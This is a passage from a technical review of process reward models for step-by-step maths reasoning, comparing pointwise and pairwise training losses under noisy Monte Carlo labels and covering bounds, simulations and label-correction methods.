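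Training therefore does not set the absolute level of the scores, as in Luo and colleagues' pairwise scorer. In one correct solution that Guan and colleagues print, the first step loads a software library and scores −0.46. In another, the first step writes down the coordinates of five points and scores −0.77. The last scored steps reach 1.00 and almost 1.00. A threshold of 0 would report an error in the first step of both solutions.

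How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Tree search repeatedly chooses among siblings, so a constant they share has little effect on the choice. Beam search is harder because it compares partial solutions with different prefixes. Best-of-N is the hardest case because independently sampled solutions usually share only the problem, so only their first steps are siblings.

Best-of-N can still work, probably for several reasons. One network scores all prefixes with the same parameters, so if it learns from sibling steps to score false identities lower, it will often do so in other solutions too. Nothing in the data encourages it to learn a different arbitrary constant for each prefix. However, the loss does not guarantee this behavior.

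rStar-Math has a more direct safeguard in its pairs of final steps. These compare complete solutions to the same problem, which is exactly the comparison that selecting a final answer requires. Guan and colleagues choose the solution with the highest score after the search, so this exception to the sibling rule may be essential to their result. PRISM has no such pairs, but its starting point already had a meaningful level from cross-entropy training. A pairwise loss does little to correct that level, and a short period of retraining may also do little to destroy it.

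Neither paper reports an experiment that measures how much its safeguard contributes. Researchers could train the rStar-Math scorer without its final-step pairs, or train PRISM from a plain language model, and then compare the results on sibling choices and best-of-N.

### Sibling sentences outside mathematics

Open-ended requests, such as writing a letter, have no final answer to check. *OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) obtains step preferences for them from outcome reward models. It samples many answers to each request, splits them into sentences and merges sentences that differ by only a few characters. The result is a tree in which answers with similar openings share a branch. Each complete answer gets the average score of several outcome reward models, and each sentence gets the average score of all answers that pass through it. If the answers that pass through one sentence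 score 0.9 and 0.5, the sentence gets 0.7, and a sibling with an average of 0.4 becomes the rejected alternative.

The shared prefix is only approximate here, because merged sentences need not be identical. Sentences that differ only by a number or a missing "not" may be merged, so the difference between two siblings can come partly from earlier text. The labels also inherit any bias in the outcome reward models, such as scoring long answers higher.

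The scorer learns from both pairs of partial answers and pairs of complete answers with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the pairs of complete answers link branches much as the final-step pairs do in rStar-Math. *OpenPRM* reports an improvement of 3 to 5% over existing outcome reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer prefers the better of two complete answers. This result is therefore only indirect evidence about the quality of the sentence scores.

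## Why ranking losses can help when labels are wrong

Guan and colleagues chose a ranking loss for rStar-Math because they trusted the order of two clearly separated steps more than the estimates used to order them. Whether this is a good reason depends on the kind of errors in the estimates. If labels flip at random, a ranking loss has no advantage over cross-entropy in principle. But if the errors raise or lower the estimates for all the alternatives after a prefix together, comparing those alternatives with each other removes much of the error.

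### Two errors in Monte Carlo labels

A Monte Carlo label can mark a wrong step as correct because the completer fixes the error, or a correct step as wrong because the completer makes a mistake later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives an example of a scorer learning each kind of error. The scorer, trained on Monte Carlo labels, gives 0.89 to a step that factorises 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. In another solution, it gives 0.40 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

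The paper also compares any-success labels with human labels from PRM800K. Across seven completers, the two agreed on 61% to 67% of the steps. Larger completers, which tend to repair more errors, were not more accurate. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a maths model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. The paper does not give the share of correct steps, so it is unclear how much better the labels are than a trivial baseline.

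*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied where these labeling errors occur. It used four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to label the ProcessBench solutions, placing the error at the first step from which the completer found no successful continuation. It compared these labels with the first errors that experts had marked, and measured how often each completer solved each problem from scratch. The labels placed the error too early mainly on problems that the completer rarely solved. The stronger Qwen completer's labels placed the error too late mainly on problems that it usually solved, while a Llama completer's late labels were spread more evenly. On problems that the completers usually solved, the labels often missed the error by only a few steps.

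### Better labels with the same loss

*Noise-aware Learning* handles the two errors separately and keeps cross-entropy throughout. For wrong steps that the completer repairs, it uses a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being scored. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the cosine example, both successful continuations from step 3 correct the false identity, so the estimate should fall from 2/8 to 0/8. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this check raised agreement with the human labels for all seven completers, in one case from 61% to 68%.

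The remaining errors are mostly correct steps with low labels. To reduce them, the method trains a scorer and compares its scores with the labels. Where the two differ by more than 0.3, the score replaces the label, and training continues on the new labels. Two more rounds use thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. If a step has the label 0 and a score of 0.8, its new label is 0.8. The cross-entropy gradient p − y is then zero at the current score, so the procedure in effect ignores labels that are far from the scorer's output. This helps if the scorer is right more often than the labels it replaces, but it also preserves any systematic mistake the scorer has learned.

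The three scorers below, from January 2026, use the same 128,000 solutions and the same 7-billion-parameter base model:

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | OlympiadBench: errors located | OlympiadBench: flawless solutions accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| After the judge's corrections | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% | 74.7% |
| After three rounds of replacement | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% | 75.9% |

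The 27-point F1 gain is large, but best-of-8 accuracy only matches majority voting, at 75.8%. The paper credits the replacement rounds with correcting low labels on correct steps. On OlympiadBench, however, the share of flawless solutions accepted hardly changed, and almost all of the gain came from flawed solutions. On Omni-MATH, the share of flawless solutions accepted rose from 55.7% to 61.9%.

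The paper describes cross-entropy as sensitive to noisy supervision. It mentions the process Q-value model as an alternative but does not test a ranking loss. Its results show how much a pointwise loss can gain from better labels.

### Random errors give ranking no advantage

Suppose that 30% of wrong steps get the label 1 and 10% of correct steps get the label 0, at random. If a step is correct with probability p, the probability that its label is 1 is

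0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.3.

Cross-entropy trains the score towards this value, which rises with p, so the steps keep their order but their scores change. A step with p = 0.4 gets a score of 0.54 and crosses a threshold of 0.5. Since a step with p = 0.5 gets a score of 0.6, raising the threshold to 0.6 corrects every such decision without a new loss.

The change in level does affect how the product rule ranks solutions. A solution with ten steps at p = 0.99 has a true product of 0.90, and one with three steps at p = 0.9 has a true product of 0.73. After the noise, the products are 0.33 and 0.59, so the product rule ranks the shorter solution higher, while the minimum rule still ranks the longer one higher.

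Pairs can seem more robust to labeling errors than single labels. Suppose that each label flips independently with probability 20%, and a pair contains one correct and one wrong step. Both labels are right 64% of the time, which gives the right order, and both are wrong 4% of the time, which reverses it. In the other 32% of cases, the labels are equal and the pair gives no preference. The share of untied pairs in the wrong order is therefore 4%/68%, or about 5.9%, compared with 20% of single labels that are wrong.

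Cross-entropy can extract the same information from these labels. It trains the correct step towards a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one towards 0.2. The corresponding logits are 1.39 and −1.39, a gap of 2.77. The Bradley-Terry loss on the untied pairs trains towards odds of 64 to 4, or 16 to 1, which gives the same logit gap, since ln 16 is 2.77.

The 5.9% also applies only to pairs that really contain one correct and one wrong step, and a developer with noisy labels does not know which pairs these are. Two correct steps get different labels 32% of the time, and so do two wrong ones. If half of all steps are correct and steps are paired at random, 100 preferences consist of 64 in the right order, 4 reversed and 32 between equally good steps. Both labels are wrong in each reversed pair, and one is wrong in each pair of equally good steps, so 40 of the 200 labels are wrong, which is still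 20%.

The 32 false preferences point in random directions. They add variance to the training updates but do not systematically favour either step. Random errors also add variance to a pointwise loss, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, calculate for cross-entropy. If a share η of the labels flips, the average squared gradient on the logit of a perfectly trained scorer is

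(1 − 4η) × p(1 − p) + η.

If a step has probability p of being labeled correct before any errors are added, the variance of its label is p(1 − p). Flipping 20% of labels at random raises this variance from 0.05 to 0.18 for a step with p = 0.95, but leaves it at 0.25 for a step with p = 0.5. Random errors therefore add the most noise to the clearest steps, and averaging it out takes more data.

### Errors that a whole context shares

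The error rates that Ding and colleagues measured vary with the problem, so a threshold chosen on easy problems can fail on hard ones even when correct steps still rank above their wrong siblings. When that ranking holds, a network trained with cross-entropy would choose correctly between siblings if it learned its targets exactly. A ranking loss can help when the network learns its targets imperfectly.

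Lee and colleagues analyse this situation in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (September 2026). Their data consist of contexts, several actions in each context, and a reward for each action. For a step scorer, the context can be a prefix, the actions its possible next steps, and the rewards their Monte Carlo estimates. The expected reward has two parts:

reward = f(context, action) + b(context).

The scorer has to learn f, but the rewards also include a shift b, which is the same for all actions in a context. This shift can depend on the context in any way, including one that the scorer cannot express. Regression on values minimises the squared difference between score and reward. Regression on differences fits the difference between two actions' scores to the difference between their rewards. Both actions come from the same context, so b cancels.

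A small example shows what can go wrong without this cancellation. Suppose a scorer can tell whether a step checks an earlier calculation, but not whether the problem is hard. Checking raises q by 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9 on an easy problem and from 0.2 to 0.3 on a hard one. The training data have four siblings for each problem. One of them checks a calculation on the easy problem, and three do on the hard problem. The average reward is then

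- (0.9 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0.45 for steps that check;
- (3 × 0.8 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65 for steps that do not.

Regression on values scores the useful steps lower because they are more common on the hard problem, whereas regression on differences scores them 0.1 higher. A large network that reads the whole prefix can detect much of the difficulty, so its bias should be smaller.

### The bounds for a finite set of scorers

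Choosing between actions requires only the right differences within a context. Lee and colleagues therefore bound the mean squared error E that remains after subtracting each context's average from both the scores and the true expected rewards. For a finite set of M possible scorers, each of the following bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Values: E ≤ 2ε + [(22F² + 4FR)/n + 18σ²/N] × ln(M/δ)
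- Differences: E ≤ (8/3) × [7F²/n + (12σ² + 8FR)/N] × ln(2M/δ)

n is the number of contexts, and N is the total number of labelled actions. F is the largest absolute score that any scorer in the set can give, R is the largest absolute reward, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The misspecification ε is the mean squared error of the best scorer in the set, before subtracting the averages.

The first bound includes the term 2ε, which is not divided by n or N, so more data do not remove it. The second bound has no such term. In the proof, one ε is the error of the best available scorer, and the other comes from bounding how much worse the trained scorer can be. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.2 across contexts and no scorer in the set can express any of it, ε can be as large as 0.04. At that value, the first bound stays above 0.08 however many contexts there are.

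The FR term also changes, from 1/n to 1/N, which matters when the shift makes the rewards much larger than the differences the scorer has to learn. The constants partly offset the gain. With eight actions per context, the coefficient of FR/n falls from 4 to 2.7, but with two actions it rises to 10.7. Bounds of this kind have loose constants, so these figures do not predict which method will do better on a small dataset.

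An upper bound alone also does not show that regression on values will fail. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a case where regression on values makes avoidable mistakes with high probability, while the chance that regression on differences chooses the best actions quickly approaches 1 as the number of contexts grows.

### When absolute values help

For scorers that are linear in their features, neither method always has the better bound. The bound for regression on values again includes the misspecification terms, which vanish if the scorer can represent the rewards exactly. Which bound is better then depends on how the features vary. The main noise terms are at most σ²d/N for values and σ²d′/N for differences, where d is the number of features and d′ is the number of independent feature directions that vary within a context. d′ is never larger than d, but a sharper analysis of regression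 on values removes the apparent advantage this gives differences. Smaller terms can favour either method, depending on whether informative comparisons are common.

Sibling steps with different labels can be rare in the training data for step scorers. In the multimodal training set that Li and colleagues used, only 3.6% of the steps have the label 0. At that rate, eight independently sampled siblings would all have the label 1 about three quarters of the time. A loss that compares yes/no labels would then provide no training signal, while a pointwise loss would still provide one from all eight steps.

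Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulation with 200 contexts and eight actions in each. The best action depends on one binary feature, and in each context one of the feature's values is sampled more often than the other. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best action. The table shows the regret of regression on values minus that of regression on differences, so a positive number means regression on differences did better. The size of the shift is relative to the typical size of the action's own value.

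| Share of actions with the rarer value | No shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.016 | +0.198 |
| 50% | −0.000 | +0.000 | +0.005 |

If the rarer value never occurs, differences contain no information about it, so regression on values is far better. If it occurs 2% of the time, a shift of 0.5 is enough to make regression on differences better. At 50%, the methods hardly differ, because the shift is no longer correlated with the sampled actions and so does not bias regression on values. Likewise, in the example of the checking steps, the bias would disappear if half of the siblings on each problem checked a calculation.

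Another experiment used complete responses to 1,000 prompts, with rewards from three published reward models. Linear scorers trained on differences chose better responses when each training prompt had at least 64 labelled responses. With 512 responses per prompt, their regret was 10% to 24% lower. Step scorers usually have far fewer alternatives per prefix; for example, rStar-Math samples eight.

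Lee and colleagues also trained small scorers on top of a frozen language model to guide a search through competition problems. They compared a pairwise Bradley-Terry loss with regression on values, using the same candidate steps for both, unlike in rStar-Math's own comparison. The theorems for squared differences do not directly apply to the Bradley-Terry loss. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 of 100 problems using the pairwise loss and 15 using regression. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10. Each result comes from one search run, so differences of one and three problems could easily be due to chance.

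### Which step losses fit the assumption

The assumption fits sibling losses best. In the pairwise loss of Luo and colleagues and in most of rStar-Math's pairs, the two steps share a problem, a prefix and a completer. rStar-Math's pairs of final steps share only the problem and the completer, so a shift caused by the problem's difficulty cancels, but one caused by the earlier steps does not.

This explanation applies less well to the process Q-value loss, which compares steps at different depths, because a later prefix can have a different shift from an earlier one. Even a shift common to the whole solution does not fully cancel, because the reference score stays at 0.

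A stronger completer rarely raises the success probabilities of two steps by exactly the same amount, even when the steps are siblings. Suppose a weak completer succeeds with probability 0.95 after a correct step and 0.25 after its wrong sibling. A stronger completer might succeed with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80, because it repairs most of the wrong step's errors. The difference falls from 0.70 to 0.19, so regression on differences would learn a different gap. The order stays the same, so a loss that uses only the order can still learn from the pair. But the any-success rule with eight continuations would almost always label both steps 1 and lose the order, so ranking needs the underlying probability estimates here.

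Some label errors reverse the order of two steps, because a wrong step can lead the completer to the right answer more often than its correct sibling does. Sampling more continuations would only make this false preference more certain. The Bradley-Terry loss has no built-in protection against such a pair. If the correct step's logit is 5 higher, the mislabeled pair produces a gradient of magnitude 0.99 on each logit, close to the maximum of 1.

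### Discarding pairs and ignoring labels

Methods that train on order often select their data too, and the selection can help by itself. Suppose a correct step has q = 0.6 and its wrong sibling has q = 0.3, with eight continuations for each. The correct step has more successes 84% of the time, the two tie 9% of the time, and the wrong step has more 7% of the time. Keeping only pairs in which one step leads by at least three successes discards half of the pairs but lowers the share of reversed preferences among the rest from 7.3% to 1.2%. This filter also removes many false preferences between equally good steps. Two siblings with q = 0.5 have different estimates 80% of the time, but differ by three or more successes only 21% of the time.

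rStar-Math selects the steps with the highest and lowest estimates, which should have a similar effect when siblings really differ in quality. A developer can train a pointwise loss on the same selected steps, so a fair test of order-based learning has to use this selection for both losses. PRISM's test of its loss on identical steps did so, and the pairwise loss reduced false positives more, but its step labels came from people.

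Training can also select labels by leaving out doubtful ones. The process Q-value loss ignores the order among wrong steps, and training with cross-entropy can skip steps or whole solutions, as in Qwen's filtering.

The multimodal experiments of Li and colleagues show the effect of selection with the loss held fixed at cross-entropy. They started from 565,000 solutions with 16 continuations per step and any-success labels, and trained scorers on three subsets of 25% each:

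| Subset | Steps with the label 0 | Average success rate | Rank by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with both labels first, then random ones | 11.0% | 0.72 | 1 |
| Solutions with the lowest success rates | 12.6% | 0.60 | 2 |
| Random solutions | 3.6% | 0.86 | 3 |

More examples of wrong steps helped. The subset with higher success rates did better than the one with a similar number of wrong steps but lower success rates. Li and colleagues attribute this to steps that are labeled 1 even though only a few of 16 continuations succeed, which they argue behave like wrong steps with flipped labels. Selecting solutions by both the number of wrong steps and the success rate matched the performance of the full dataset with 10% of the solutions.

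### Correcting the pointwise loss

If the error rates are known, a pointwise loss can correct for them directly. Let μ be the probability that a correct example gets the label 0, and ν the probability that a wrong one gets the label 1. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a corrected loss whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label. For cross-entropy, this amounts to replacing the label y with

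(y − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, as in the earlier calculation, a label of 1 becomes 1.17 and a label of 0 becomes −0.5. In a group of steps with p = 0.4, 54% are labelled 1, so the average corrected label is 0.54 × 1.17 − 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.4. Cross-entropy then trains the score towards p, the right value.

The correction increases the variance of the labels by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. A label above 1 also makes the loss fall without limit as the score approaches 1, which rewards a large network for memorising the example. Forward correction avoids this problem by converting the score p into 0.6p + 0.3 before comparing it with the observed label, so the loss cannot fall below zero.

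Both corrections require the error rates. CleanRM, published in October 2026, uses a small set of clean labels to estimate them separately for each example. It selects rates that make the corrected data resemble the clean data, in both the texts and their labels. Pan and colleagues tested it on whole responses, not reasoning steps. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with a probability that varied between examples. The table shows R², the share of the variance in the clean test labels that the scores explain. R² is negative when the scores do worse than a constant prediction.

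| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Separate rates, corrected loss | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Much of the gain comes from the separate error rates. The full method also had a higher R² than all 20 competing methods, although some had a lower mean absolute error on each dataset. Pan and colleagues leave a pairwise version to future work, so the results do not show whether a ranking loss would need the correction less.

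Human labels for reasoning steps, such as those in PRM800K, could serve as the clean set. Very hard problems would still be difficult. If a correct step has a 0.1% probability of success, as in the tan 100° example, μ is 0.992 with eight continuations. With ν near 0, the rare label of 1 becomes about 125, so a few lucky continuations would dominate training. A ranking loss would not do much better, because nearly all siblings would tie at zero.

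In *SCAN*, Ding and colleagues use a simpler correction. Near the first step without a successful continuation, they divide each Monte Carlo estimate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem 25% of the time, a step with two successful continuations out of eight gets the label 1 instead of 0.25. If it always solves the problem, the label stays at 0.25. The division reduces the problem's influence on a pointwise label, much as comparing siblings removes it from a pair. With cross-entropy loss, this correction and selecting problems that the completer usually solves together raised ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1.

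### Tests with known label errors

Adding known errors to clean labels would distinguish between these explanations better than comparing scorers on Monte Carlo data, where the errors are unknown. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does this for preferences between whole responses. Its reward model scored 0.843 on RewardBench without added noise, 0.804 with 25% of the training labels replaced by arbitrary ones, 0.757 with 50% replaced, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them replaced. Random errors therefore do harm a model trained on preferences, but finding out whether they harm it less than a pointwise model would require training a pointwise model on the same corrupted data.

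For step scorers, such a test could train one scorer with cross-entropy and another with a pairwise loss on the same sibling steps from PRM800K. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the two scorers should choose between siblings about equally well. In a second version with the same overall error rate, correct steps could be labeled wrong more often on hard problems, and wrong steps labeled correct more often on easy ones. If errors shared by steps from the same problem explain the advantage of ranking, the pairwise scorer should do better only in the second version, and dividing out each problem's success rate should close part of the gap.
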